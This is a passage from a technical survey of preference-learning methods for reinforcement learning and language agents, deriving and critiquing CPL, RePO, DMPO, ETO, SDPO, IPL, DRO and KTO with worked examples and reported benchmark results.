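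These results support CPL where segments start in different states or stop early, because people took the start and end into account. They do not test random transitions, because the van always went where the participant would expect, so no clip showed a good decision with an unlucky result.

The two definitions of regret also differ slightly. Knox and colleagues assign zero regret to any best action. In CPL without a reference, two equally good actions each have probability one half and an advantage of $\alpha\log\tfrac12\approx-0.69\alpha$, so a segment is scored as worse if it passes through states with several good options. The difference shrinks as $\alpha$ does, but the human study gives no evidence that people judge segments this way.

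### What raters believe about the agent

The regret model compares each action with the best course, so it assumes that the rater expects the agent to act optimally afterwards. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) questions this assumption. Its example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a car that cannot exactly follow the demonstrated path may go over the edge. A rater who expects perfect driving would prefer the cliff road and could train a mediocre driver to take it.

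Dandekar and colleagues replace $A^*$ in the regret model with $A^{\pi_b}$, the advantage of an action if the agent then follows a policy $\pi_b$ that the rater imagines. When they primed human raters' beliefs about the agent's abilities, the raters' preferences changed by a statistically significant amount. The same clips can therefore produce different comparisons depending on what raters have heard about the agent.

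This matters for CPL because only the optimal advantage equals a log-ratio of policies. For an imagined policy that is not optimal, a term that depends on the state remains:

$$A^{\pi_b}(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}+c(s),\qquad c(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{A^{\pi_b}(s,a)/\beta}$$

The policy $\pi'$ makes the best penalised choice at $s$, assuming that $\pi_b$ chooses all later actions. $c(s)$ is a normalising term like the one CPL was meant to avoid, and it differs between states.

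In the two-step tree, suppose the rater expects the agent to make its second choice at random. Going left and going right then both have an expected reward of 1, so the rater prefers each of them half the time, and CPL learns to go left 50 per cent of the time instead of 61. At "left", the better action has an advantage of 1 over random choice, while its log-ratio under the optimal policy is 0.566. The difference, $c(\text{left})$, is 0.434.

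Whether 50 per cent is a mistake depends on the agent. If training will never teach it to choose well at the second step, the rater is right to see no benefit in going left. Dandekar and colleagues therefore define the ideal belief as the one that leads to the best policy training can produce from the given set of clips. This belief is that the agent will behave optimally if preferences are unlimited and noiseless and the agent can represent any policy, conditions close to those of CPL's convergence theorem. The ideal belief is often different when data is limited or the agent is weaker. In their simulations, beliefs closest to the ideal usually gave the best results. They use the ideal as a reference point and do not propose computing it in practice.

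### Regret in language models

When CPL appeared, Hejna and colleagues thought multi-turn dialogue was a promising use for it, but they knew of no dataset of preferences over such dialogue. Robotics researchers later took up the method. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to chains of reasoning, where a rater or another model compares partly finished solutions.

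Kim and colleagues argue, based on research in cognitive psychology, that people judge an unfinished argument by imagining how it will continue and what else its author could have written. Their argument also applies to some automatic labels. A common way to score a reasoning step is to have the model complete the solution from that step many times and count how often the final answer is right. This score depends on how well the model continues, so it cannot be a reward for the step alone.

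Their method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), compares the best achievable value with what the policy that wrote the text would achieve after the step. Calling that policy $\mu$, the score of a step is

$$Q^{\mu}(s,a)-V^*(s)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}-\beta\,D(s,a)$$

where $D(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of the KL divergences $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*)$ at all later steps. CPL would include only the log-ratio. The extra term lowers the score of a step that leads to places where $\mu$ tends to go wrong. It is zero if $\mu$ is already optimal from then on.

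The term corrects the error in the tree. If $\mu$ makes the second choice at random, $D$ is 0.434 after going left and 0 after going right. Left then scores $0.194-0.434=-0.240$, the same as right, so a rater who prefers each direction equally often is consistent with an optimal policy that goes left 61 per cent of the time. CPL would infer from the same ratings that the optimal policy goes left 50 per cent of the time.

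The correction works only if the rater has $\mu$ in mind. Automatic labels meet this condition when $\mu$ itself completes the solutions. A person may imagine a writer more or less capable than $\mu$, and the priming study by Dandekar and colleagues suggests that this image is easy to change. Kim and colleagues report consistent gains on tests of mathematical reasoning and on human-preference data. These gains are evidence that the method is useful, but a loss can improve a model's answers without describing its raters correctly.

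### If raters judge partly by outcome

Neither regret nor RePO's version of it gives an action credit for luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the quality of a decision or the desirability of its outcome, and that training or interface design can influence which. They suggest that the deterministic formula for regret would fit people who judge by outcomes, even when transitions are random, because it includes the start and end states without removing the effect of chance. In the general identity, such a person's score is the sum of the log-ratios plus the surprises. CPL would then handle different starts and early stops correctly but would share DPO's problem with chance.

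Most raters may fall somewhere in between. Let $w$ be the weight they give to luck, so that a segment's score is

$$\sum_t\gamma^tA^*(s_t,a_t)+w\sum_t\gamma^{t+1}\Big(V^*(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big)$$

In the earlier gamble, which is better on average but usually loses, CPL with unlimited data would learn the following policies.

| Weight on luck, $w$ | Probability of gambling |
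|---|---|
| 0 | 0.562 |
| 0.5 | 0.529 |
| 0.69 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.447 |

If people give moderate weight to outcomes, the policy becomes too cautious, and above a weight of about 0.69 the policy prefers the worse action. As with DPO, the policy is not cautious enough when an action usually succeeds but occasionally causes a disaster.

A reward model whose input includes the outcome again avoids these errors, because the effect of luck averages to zero over fresh attempts for any value of $w$. A policy optimised against it would gamble 56 per cent of the time.

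## The view that the penalty should cover the states visited

Contrastive Preference Learning avoids the normalising terms by changing the assumption about how people judge. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) changes the penalty instead. Its method, DMPO, penalises a policy for visiting different states and actions from its reference policy, whereas DPO penalises it only for choosing differently in the states it reaches. The resulting formula for the optimum has a single normalising constant, which cancels when DMPO averages over the length of each trajectory.

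### Learning from failed attempts

Shi and colleagues wanted to improve on Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization (ETO), a method for training language agents, which are language models that act in an environment by writing commands. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes ETO, which first trains a model to imitate expert trajectories. The model then attempts each training task once. If its final reward differs from the expert's, the two trajectories form a pair, and the one with the higher reward is the winner. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the improved model can produce new failures for another round.

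Song and colleagues treat a whole trajectory as one answer to the task instruction, so the partition function cancels as it does for two answers to one prompt. They also mask the environment's messages, as multi-turn DPO does. Compared with imitation alone, ETO raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's average reward from 63.1 to 67.4 out of 100 on shopping tasks and from 53.0 to 65.0 on unfamiliar science tasks. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) still uses the same derivation but describes the resulting supervision as coarse.

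### One constant for the whole problem

The occupancy measure $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the distribution of state–action pairs that a policy visits, with later visits discounted. For trajectories of $T$ steps,

$$d^\pi(s,a)=\frac{1}{N_T}\sum_{t<T}\gamma^t P_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a),\qquad N_T=1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}=\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

where dividing by $N_T$ makes the values add up to one. DMPO's objective is

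$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}[r(s,a)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(d^\pi\,\|\,d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big)$$

This looks like the single-choice problem with a state–action pair in place of an answer, so Shi and colleagues use the same solution:

$$d^{\pi^*}(s,a)=\frac1Z\,d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta},\qquad r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,a)}+\beta\log Z$$

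Here $Z$ is a sum over all state–action pairs, so it is the same in every state. But a discounted return over $T$ steps contains $N_T\beta\log Z$, and $N_T$ depends on the trajectory's length. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each return by $N_T$. The Bradley–Terry model then compares weighted averages of the rewards, and the $\beta\log Z$ terms cancel because each average contains one.

The occupancy measures themselves are unknown, but their ratio is easy to compute. A language agent's state is the full transcript so far, so it can reach a given state in only one way. The probability of a pair is the product of the probabilities of all the actions and responses that lead to it, and the environment's part is the same under both policies. This leaves

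$$\log\frac{d^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)}{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s_t,a_t)}=\sum_{k=0}^{t}\log\frac{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_k\mid s_k)}$$

The first action's log-ratio appears in the sums for all $T$ steps, and the last action's in only one. Collecting the terms gives the action at step $t$ the weight

$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{1}{N_T}\sum_{j=t}^{T-1}\gamma^j=\frac{\gamma^t(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}$$

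The DMPO loss compares the weighted sums for the winner $\tau^+$ and the loser $\tau^-$. If $\ell_t$ is the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ of the action at step $t$, then

$$S_\theta(\tau)=\beta\sum_{t<T}\phi(t,T)\,\ell_t,\qquad \mathcal L_{\mathrm{DMPO}}=-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(S_\theta(\tau^+)-S_\theta(\tau^-)\big)\big]$$

(Shi and colleagues' printed formula for the occupancy measure leaves out the probability of the last action. Taken literally, it would give the final action of every trajectory no weight, but their loss is the one above.)

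For a trajectory of three steps, the weights are as follows.

| | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMPO, $\gamma=0$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DMPO, $\gamma=0.5$ | 1 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| DMPO, $\gamma=0.9$ | 1 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| DMPO, $\gamma$ close to 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| ETO | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No value of $\gamma$ gives the equal weights of ETO. DMPO always counts early actions more.

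### Why the two derivations disagree

Shi and colleagues argue that the ordinary penalty cannot work in tasks with several turns, because $Z(s)$ depends on the state and so does not cancel. This contradicts the multi-step derivation, in which the intermediate values cancel if transitions are deterministic. The disagreement comes from the formula they cite, $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r}$, which solves a problem with a single choice. Applied at every step of a longer task, it gives

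$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)=\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+\sum_t\beta\log Z(s_t)$$

and nothing removes the last sum. But a policy that follows this formula ignores everything after the current step. In the two-step tree, it would go left half the time instead of 61 per cent. It would also leave normalising terms of 1.434 for a path through "left" and 1 for a path through "right".

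The correct formula uses $Q^*$ instead of $r$. The value of a first move then includes the soft value of the state it leads to (the same 1.434 or 1), which cancels the term at the second step. ETO's loss is therefore correct if the transcript determines the environment's next message.

This condition may not hold in ETO's own test environments, which Song and colleagues describe as partially observable. An agent may not know which drawer holds the mug it is looking for, so what it finds when it opens one is random from its point of view. The surprise terms of the general identity therefore remain, even if the penalty is changed.

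### Visits that no policy can produce

DMPO's formula for $d^{\pi^*}$ assumes that a policy can have any distribution of visits, but an agent can act in a kitchen only as often as it enters the kitchen. The two-step tree, with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma$ close to 1, shows what happens if we ignore this constraint.

| State and action | Share of visits, reference policy | Reward | Share of visits, formula |
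|---|---|---|---|
| Start, go left | 0.25 | 0 | 0.112 |
| Start, go right | 0.25 | 0 | 0.112 |
| Left, better action | 0.125 | 2 | 0.415 |
| Left, worse action | 0.125 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Right, either action | 0.125 each | 1 | 0.152 each |

According to the formula, 78 per cent of all steps should be second steps. But every run has one first step and one second step, so no policy can do this.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum may be unattainable for some rewards because each state contains the previous one, and write that DMPO "serves as a good approximation". They add that it is exact in many cases but don't identify them.

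We can find one such case by rewriting the penalty. When no state can repeat,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(d^\pi\,\|\,d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\phi(t,T)\;\mathbb E_\pi\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The penalty on visits is thus the ordinary penalty on choices with a different coefficient at each step. Early choices are penalized more heavily because they affect which states the policy visits at all later steps. The derivation works backwards from the end as before, with $\beta\phi(t,T)$ in place of $\beta$, and the intermediate values again cancel if transitions are deterministic. If all trajectories also have the same length and start in the same state, the result is exactly the DMPO loss.

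In the tree, the best policy under this penalty goes left 55 per cent of the time. The weighted sum of its log-ratios is 0.5 higher for the best left path than for a right path, which matches the difference between their average rewards. So the loss can be correct even though it is derived from a formula that describes impossible visits.

The rewritten penalty also casts doubt on DMPO's main motivation. A model that imitates an expert may make a small mistake, reach a state the expert never visited, and then make more mistakes. Shi and colleagues expect a penalty on visits to steer the model back to states the expert visited, as it can in imitation learning. But a mistake stays in the transcript, so a language agent whose state is its transcript can never return to the expert's states after making one.

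### What averaging over length changes

The exact result above requires equal lengths, but a failed attempt is often longer or shorter than the expert's. When the lengths differ, averaging the reward over steps changes what the Bradley–Terry model predicts. With $\gamma$ close to 1, buying the right product in ten steps earns an average of 0.1 per step. Buying a product that earns half the reward in four steps averages 0.125, so the model predicts that people would usually prefer the worse purchase, although the training data label the better one as the winner.

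Actions shared by both trajectories also no longer cancel. Suppose a winner of 5 steps and a loser of 20 begin with the same two actions. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the second action has weight 0.8 in the winner and 0.95 in the loser, so training on this pair lowers the action's probability even though it did not distinguish success from failure. The effect is small at $\gamma=0.5$, where the two weights are 0.48 and 0.50.

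Shi and colleagues say their derivation explains why length normalisation had already helped in SimPO, a variant of DPO that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. But the length-dependent constant comes from their formula, and the multi-step derivation has no such constant for complete trajectories, whatever their lengths. Length normalisation may still help in practice. *When and What to Teach* (2026), on training web agents, scores a trajectory by its average log-probability per turn, which corrects for length without favouring early turns.

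### Shopping, science and housework

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on three simulated environments that Song and colleagues had used. In WebShop, an agent buys a product that matches a description. In ScienceWorld, it carries out elementary science experiments, and in ALFWorld it does household tasks. Expert trajectories average 4.9 turns in WebShop, 14.4 in ScienceWorld and 10.1 in ALFWorld. WebShop and ScienceWorld give partial credit between 0 and 1, while ALFWorld gives only 0 or 1. "Seen" tests resemble the training tasks, and "unseen" tests contain new variations.

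In every pair, the expert's trajectory was the winner and a trajectory from the imitation-trained model was the loser. The "noisy" experiments used the model's trajectories that contained repeated actions or meaningless words, and the "clean" experiments used the rest. The table gives the average rewards in the noisy experiments, with the spread over three random seeds.

| Test | Llama-2-7B, DPO | Llama-2-7B, DMPO | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, DMPO |
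|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 ± 0.002 | 0.666 ± 0.007 | 0.637 ± 0.007 | 0.643 ± 0.008 |
| ScienceWorld, seen | 0.601 ± 0.004 | 0.619 ± 0.003 | 0.700 ± 0.003 | 0.708 ± 0.015 |
| ScienceWorld, unseen | 0.576 ± 0.001 | 0.584 ± 0.005 | 0.629 ± 0.008 | 0.651 ± 0.004 |
| ALFWorld, seen | 0.474 ± 0.004 | 0.433 ± 0.004 | 0.745 ± 0.004 | 0.742 ± 0.012 |
| ALFWorld, unseen | 0.540 ± 0.005 | 0.550 ± 0.004 | 0.883 ± 0.004 | 0.888 ± 0.000 |

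DMPO did better than DPO in eight of the ten comparisons, but the largest difference, 0.041 on ALFWorld's seen tasks, favours DPO. The test sets are also small, so that difference corresponds to about six of 140 tasks. The spread over seeds does not include the uncertainty from testing on so few tasks.

The clean experiments compared DMPO with ETO on Llama-2. The last two rows below are Song and colleagues' original results for the same base model and environments.

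| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.631 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| ETO | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.611 |
| DMPO | 0.701 | 0.724 | 0.617 |
| Imitation only, original study | 0.631 | 0.674 | 0.530 |
| ETO, original study | 0.674 | 0.738 | 0.650 |

DMPO clearly beats ETO on only one of the three tests, ScienceWorld's seen tasks. The original ETO results are higher than DMPO's on both ScienceWorld tests. The two groups' results differ by 0.024 to 0.053 for ETO and by up to 0.106 for imitation alone, so differences in training can matter as much as the choice of loss.

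### Whether down-weighting late steps explains the gains

When a losing trajectory ends in twenty repetitions of the same command, most of its noise is in the late steps, where DMPO's weights are small. Shi and colleagues give this as a reason for DMPO's better results on noisy data. On WebShop, a small $\gamma$ worked best when the losing trajectories were noisy and a larger one when they were clean, which would make sense if the late steps of clean trajectories are more informative.

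Shi and colleagues also divided ScienceWorld's noisy losing trajectories into three groups by length, with the same number of pairs in each. As the losing trajectories became longer, Mistral-7B's performance fell rapidly when trained with DPO but remained steady with DMPO. They attribute this to length normalisation, but smaller weights on late steps would have the same effect. Separating the two explanations would require testing decreasing weights without normalisation, and normalisation with equal weights.

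Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, tested falling weights without an occupancy penalty or length normalisation, multiplying the log-ratio of the token at position $t$ in DPO by $\gamma^t$. They noticed that DPO changes a model's predictions most at the start of an answer, and that models are already confident about later tokens. On Arena-Hard, with answers sampled from the model being trained, these weights raised the win rates of three models from 42.4 to 47.3, from 56.7 to 66.4 and from 59.0 to 62.3 per cent. A $\gamma$ of 0.98 worked best, and values above 1, which favour late tokens, did worse than ordinary DPO.

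The shape of the decline also mattered. With Gemma-2-9B, weights that fell linearly to zero before the end of the answer scored only 59.4 per cent on Arena-Hard, and equal weights on only the opening tokens scored 57.4. Shao and colleagues write that both schemes did worse than ordinary DPO, but their figures put both slightly above its 56.7. These experiments concern tokens in a single answer, not turns in a long task, so they do not establish why DMPO worked on WebShop. They do show that down-weighting can produce gains as large as DMPO's without its theory. For long trajectories and moderate $\gamma$, DMPO's weights are in any case almost the same as $\gamma^t$, which the multi-step derivation gives for discounted rewards under the ordinary penalty.

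Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteCoder-Terminal*, later used DMPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model to work at a computer's command line. The model made two attempts in each of 602 simulated environments, and the attempt that passed more automatic checks was the winner. The success rate rose from 4.78 to 6.10 per cent on one benchmark and from 21.5 to 23.0 per cent on a second, but fell from 14.69 to 14.38 per cent on a third. The first gain is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Peng and colleagues repeat the claim that ordinary DPO is mathematically unsuitable for tasks with several turns, but they did not compare the two methods.

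### Equal segments around an error

Segment-Level Direct Preference Optimization (SDPO) uses the same occupancy framework but compares segments of equal length, so $Z$ cancels without averaging. Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025) developed it for social dialogue, in which two speakers pursue private goals. In one example, Isabelle wants to persuade Amara to go camping, but Amara wants to spend the weekend in the city.

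Training starts with conversations in which the model scored below 7 out of 10 on its goal. GPT-4o finds a turn where the model went wrong, and the model continues the conversation five times from just before that turn. If the best of the five new conversations scores higher than the original, GPT-4o picks out the segment responsible for the improvement. The program then takes a segment of the same length from the original, starting at the same point. The loss sums the log-ratios of the model's own turns with equal weights.

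This leaves out turns before the error, which were not necessarily bad, and pleasantries at the end. It also reduces the role of luck, since a model that starts the whole conversation over may score higher only because the other speaker was more agreeable. According to the preprint of the same paper, by Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), 89 per cent of the 1,019 selected segments were three turns long, counting both speakers. Three of the researchers checked 40 pairs by hand and on average found GPT-4o's choice of error clearly wrong in 2, ambiguous in about 11 and correct in the other 27.

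The results below are goal scores from 0 to 10 on SOTOPIA, a benchmark of simulated social situations. Each model talked either to a copy of itself or to GPT-4o.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, with itself | Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o | Mistral-v0.3, with itself | Mistral-v0.3, with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.81 | 7.53 | 7.89 | 7.60 |
| DPO on one turn | 7.95 | 7.80 | 8.13 | 7.83 |
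| ETO | 8.29 | 8.02 | 8.30 | 7.94 |
| DMPO | 8.28 | 8.00 | 8.34 | 7.97 |
| SDPO | 8.56 | 8.13 | 8.48 | 8.14 |

ETO and DMPO used the same pairs, so this is a direct comparison of their losses, by researchers who invented neither method. The scores differ by at most 0.04, with ETO ahead on one model and DMPO on the other. This is the best evidence against a general advantage for DMPO's penalty, although each score comes from a single test.

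SDPO led in all four columns. It also produced more words per conversation, but it kept its lead over the other multi-turn methods when Kong and colleagues ended conversations after ten turns.

### Whether equal lengths are what matters

Kong and colleagues varied segment lengths to test their theory. With Llama-3.1-8B talking to itself, pairs of three-turn segments gave a score of 8.40 and pairs of five-turn segments 8.34. Pairing three losing turns with five winning turns gave 8.07, and pairing one losing turn with three winning turns gave 7.77, slightly below imitation alone. When the losing segment was longer (three turns against one, or five against three), the model could no longer hold a conversation.

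They attribute these results to the constant $Z$, which does not cancel when the lengths differ. Another explanation is that when the losing segment has more turns, training lowers the probability of more text than it raises, which could damage a model whatever the value of $Z$. This would explain why training collapsed only when the losing segment was longer.

SDPO's loss also does not follow from its stated premises. Summing the log-ratios of the occupancy measures gives three successive actions weights of 3, 2 and 1, but the loss weights them equally. The regret model of Contrastive Preference Learning gives equal weights directly if the penalty is for leaving a reference policy. If people judge by reward, equal segment length is not enough to justify the loss, even when both segments start from the same history. The segments may stop in states with different soft values, and the other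 speaker's replies are random.

Kong and colleagues make two objections to DMPO. They say it counts the discount twice, once in the occupancy measure and again in the return. This is mistaken, because the discount in the occupancy measure cancels in the ratio $d^\pi/d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$, and the discount in the return expresses how much later rewards matter to the rater. Their second objection, that nothing justifies dividing by length, is sound. But they know of no theory for segments of unequal length either, and they acknowledge that a segment chosen to match the winner's length may include good turns or miss some of the errors.

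*Agentic-DPO* (2026) avoids the question of length by comparing single actions. Both actions start from the same state in an expert's trajectory, so they share a normalising term, and the rejected action comes from the model being trained. The method needs no failed trajectories or labels for individual steps. But the rejected action is only one step long, so if the model has found another good way to do the task, the data contain no evidence that its action would have worked.

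## The view that the remaining value term should be learned

Contrastive Preference Learning and DMPO make assumptions that remove the unknown value from the loss. The alternative is to keep the value and train a network to estimate it. This brings back a part of reinforcement learning that DPO removed, but it allows training on segments with different starts, on random transitions, and on ratings of single answers.

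### A Q-function in place of a reward model

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, developed this idea at the same time as DPO. Their method, IPL, keeps the usual assumption that people judge a segment by the rewards inside it. It takes the definition of the soft Q-value and solves it for the reward:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. Since $V$ follows from $Q$, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward, and there is no need to learn both. In the Bradley–Terry model, the score of a segment becomes

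$$S_Q(\tau)=\sum_t\Big(Q(s_t,a_t)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big)$$

Training alternates between adjusting $Q$ so that the scores match people's comparisons and updating $V$ to agree with the new $Q$. The policy then follows from the formula $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{(Q-V)/\beta}$. IPL therefore has no reward network, but it usually has separate networks for $Q$, $V$ and the policy.

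IPL does not need any terms to cancel, so segments may start anywhere. In the two-step tree, the better action at "left" has a Q-value of 2 and either action at "right" has a Q-value of 1. IPL predicts that people prefer the better action at "left" 73 per cent of the time, which is correct if they judge by reward. The optimal policy's log-ratios gave 64 per cent. If the segments stop after the first move, going left scores $1.434-1.434=0$ and going right scores $1-1=0$, so IPL correctly predicts an even split. The policy still goes left 61 per cent of the time, because IPL can learn the value of "left" from other segments that show the second step. When there is only one decision to make, there is no next state, so $Q$ equals the reward and IPL reduces to DPO.

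Averaging over next states accounts for chance. In the earlier gamble, the states after a win and after a loss have their own Q-values, 5 and 0, so IPL can fit both kinds of comparison with the safe payment. The gamble itself gets their average, 1.25. But the program has to compute that average, and a dataset normally records only one next state for each action. If the value of the recorded state replaces the average, the values telescope again and the score of a complete trajectory becomes $V(s_0)$ plus the sum of log-ratios. A won gamble and a lost one then have the same score, as in DPO. Hejna and Sadigh tested IPL on simulated robots and did not vary how random the transitions were.

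### What learning the values costs

Adding a constant to every reward changes the Q-values but not the comparisons between segments of equal length, so those comparisons cannot rule it out. In a task that never ends, with $\gamma=0.99$, an extra 0.1 per step raises every Q-value by 10. Algorithms that keep improving the policy push the Q-values upward, so the Q-values may never settle. Hejna and Sadigh therefore add a penalty on the squared rewards, which makes the best-fitting reward unique. They prove that, with finitely many states and actions, IPL then converges to the optimal policy for that reward. Without the penalty, IPL scored lower on all eight datasets in their main test, and on one its score fell from 73.6 to 10.4.

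The penalty determines which reward IPL learns but does not ensure that it is the right one. For example, if the true reward is −1 per step until a robot reaches its goal, penalizing squared rewards pulls the learned reward towards 0 and weakens the incentive to reach the goal quickly.

A second difficulty is that the implied reward depends on $V$, which changes throughout training. Training has to fit the Q-function to people's preferences and find the best policy at the same time, and an update toward either goal changes the target for the other. IPL's performance often peaked before training ended, and Hejna and Sadigh call this instability a core limitation.

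### IPL on simulated robots

The main test used the human comparisons of walking and hopping robots later used to test Contrastive Preference Learning, plus datasets of 100 or 500 comparisons of a robot arm lifting a cube or moving a can. The baseline fitted a reward model and then ran Implicit Q-Learning. IPL used the same algorithm and settings without the reward model. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the scores over five runs.

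| Dataset | Reward model | IPL |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Medium-Replay | 70.2 ± 35.0 | 73.6 ± 6.7 |
| Hopper-Medium-Expert | 103.0 ± 5.6 | 74.5 ± 10.1 |
| Walker-Medium-Replay | 68.8 ± 5.6 | 59.9 ± 5.1 |
| Walker-Medium-Expert | 109.1 ± 1.3 | 108.5 ± 0.6 |
| Lift, skilled demonstrators | 98.8 ± 2.3 | 97.6 ± 2.9 |
| Lift, mixed demonstrators | 90.0 ± 4.5 | 87.2 ± 5.3 |
| Can, skilled demonstrators | 76.4 ± 3.7 | 74.8 ± 2.4 |
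| Can, mixed demonstrators | 53.6 ± 7.9 | 57.6 ± 5.0 |

Hejna and Sadigh describe IPL as equal or better on six of the eight datasets, counting scores within 5 per cent as equal. But the reward model has the higher average on six, although four of those gaps are below 3 points. IPL's results varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 compared with 8.2 for the reward model. Hejna and Sadigh attribute this to IPL having no reward model whose errors could spread to the Q-function.

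They also ran five MetaWorld tasks with 500 to 4,000 comparisons each, labelled using the true reward. IPL did better than the baseline in 11 of the 20 combinations of task and dataset size. These figures come from the best point in training, so they don't show any later decline. IPL performed about as well as the baseline with a fifth fewer parameters, which is a modest saving.

### A rating without a partner

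Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), the method of Richemond and colleagues for single ratings, learns the soft value in a second network. At the optimum, an answer's reward minus the soft value of its prompt equals its implicit reward. DRO trains a policy $\pi_\theta$ and a value network $V_\varphi$ to satisfy this equation by minimising the squared difference between its two sides, averaged over the rated answers (Richemond and colleagues write $\tau$ for $\beta$):

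$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DRO}}(\theta,\varphi)=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y)-V_\varphi(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

Only the optimal policy and its soft value together bring this loss to zero. If every term is zero, then $\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-V(x))/\beta}$. These probabilities must add up to one, so $V(x)$ must be the soft value. Training can therefore adjust the two networks independently.

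The proof requires ratings for every answer that the reference policy could give, which no dataset has. If a prompt has only one rated answer, with reward 1, then a value of 1 with an unchanged policy fits it perfectly, but so does a value of 0 with a log-ratio of $1/\beta$. The value network therefore has to estimate from similar prompts how good the answers usually are.

Mistakes in the value carry over to the policy. In the oak-table example, the soft value is 0.295 and the optimal policy recommends soap 40.5 per cent of the time. Suppose the rated answers come from the reference policy, so that 80 per cent of them recommend bleach. The policy that minimises the loss then recommends soap 35 per cent of the time if we fix the value at 0, and 66 per cent if we fix it at 1.

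In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a fixed number from every reward for a prompt leaves the average update unchanged, because the policy generates the answers itself. When the answers come from another source, an error in the value biases the update. Richemond and colleagues bound the resulting error in the policy's log-probabilities. The bound grows with the error in the value and with $1/\beta$, and shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the one that generated the answers.

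Choosing the best $V(x)$ for the current policy eliminates the value network. The loss then becomes the variance of $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ among answers to the same prompt. But estimating the variance takes at least two answers, and with two answers the loss depends on their rewards only through the difference, so DRO becomes a pairwise method again.

If people rate outcomes with numbers, squared error has the advantage that the best fit for a random outcome is its average. Richemond and colleagues do not discuss this because they treat each answer as a single choice. In the gamble, DRO would fit $V$ plus the log-ratio to 1.25 for gambling and to 1 for the safe action, which gives the correct 56 per cent instead of DPO's 45. The advantage does not automatically extend to tasks with further choices after the random event.

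### KTO's substitute for the value

KTO does without a value network. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Each answer needs only a label of good or bad. Let $\rho=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ be the answer's log-ratio. With equal weights on good and bad answers, the loss is

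$$1-\sigma\big(\beta(\rho-z_0)\big)\ \text{ for a good answer},\qquad 1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\rho)\big)\ \text{ for a bad one}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and its reference at that prompt, which is the average log-ratio of the answers the policy would write. At the optimal policy, $\beta\rho$ is the answer's reward minus $V^*(x)$, and $\beta z_0$ is the policy's average reward minus $V^*(x)$. Subtracting one from the other gives

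$$\beta(\rho-z_0)=r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}\big[r(x,y')\big]$$

Subtracting an exact $z_0$ would therefore remove the soft value by comparing the rated answer with an average one. In the oak-table example, $z_0$ is 0.110, so the soap answer scores $0.705-0.110=0.595$, which equals its reward of 1 minus the average reward of 0.405.

Computing $z_0$ exactly would mean generating many answers to each prompt during training, which is slow. KTO instead takes a small batch of $m$ prompts with their rated answers and pairs each prompt with the answer to the next one:

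$$\hat z_0=\max\left(0,\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right)$$

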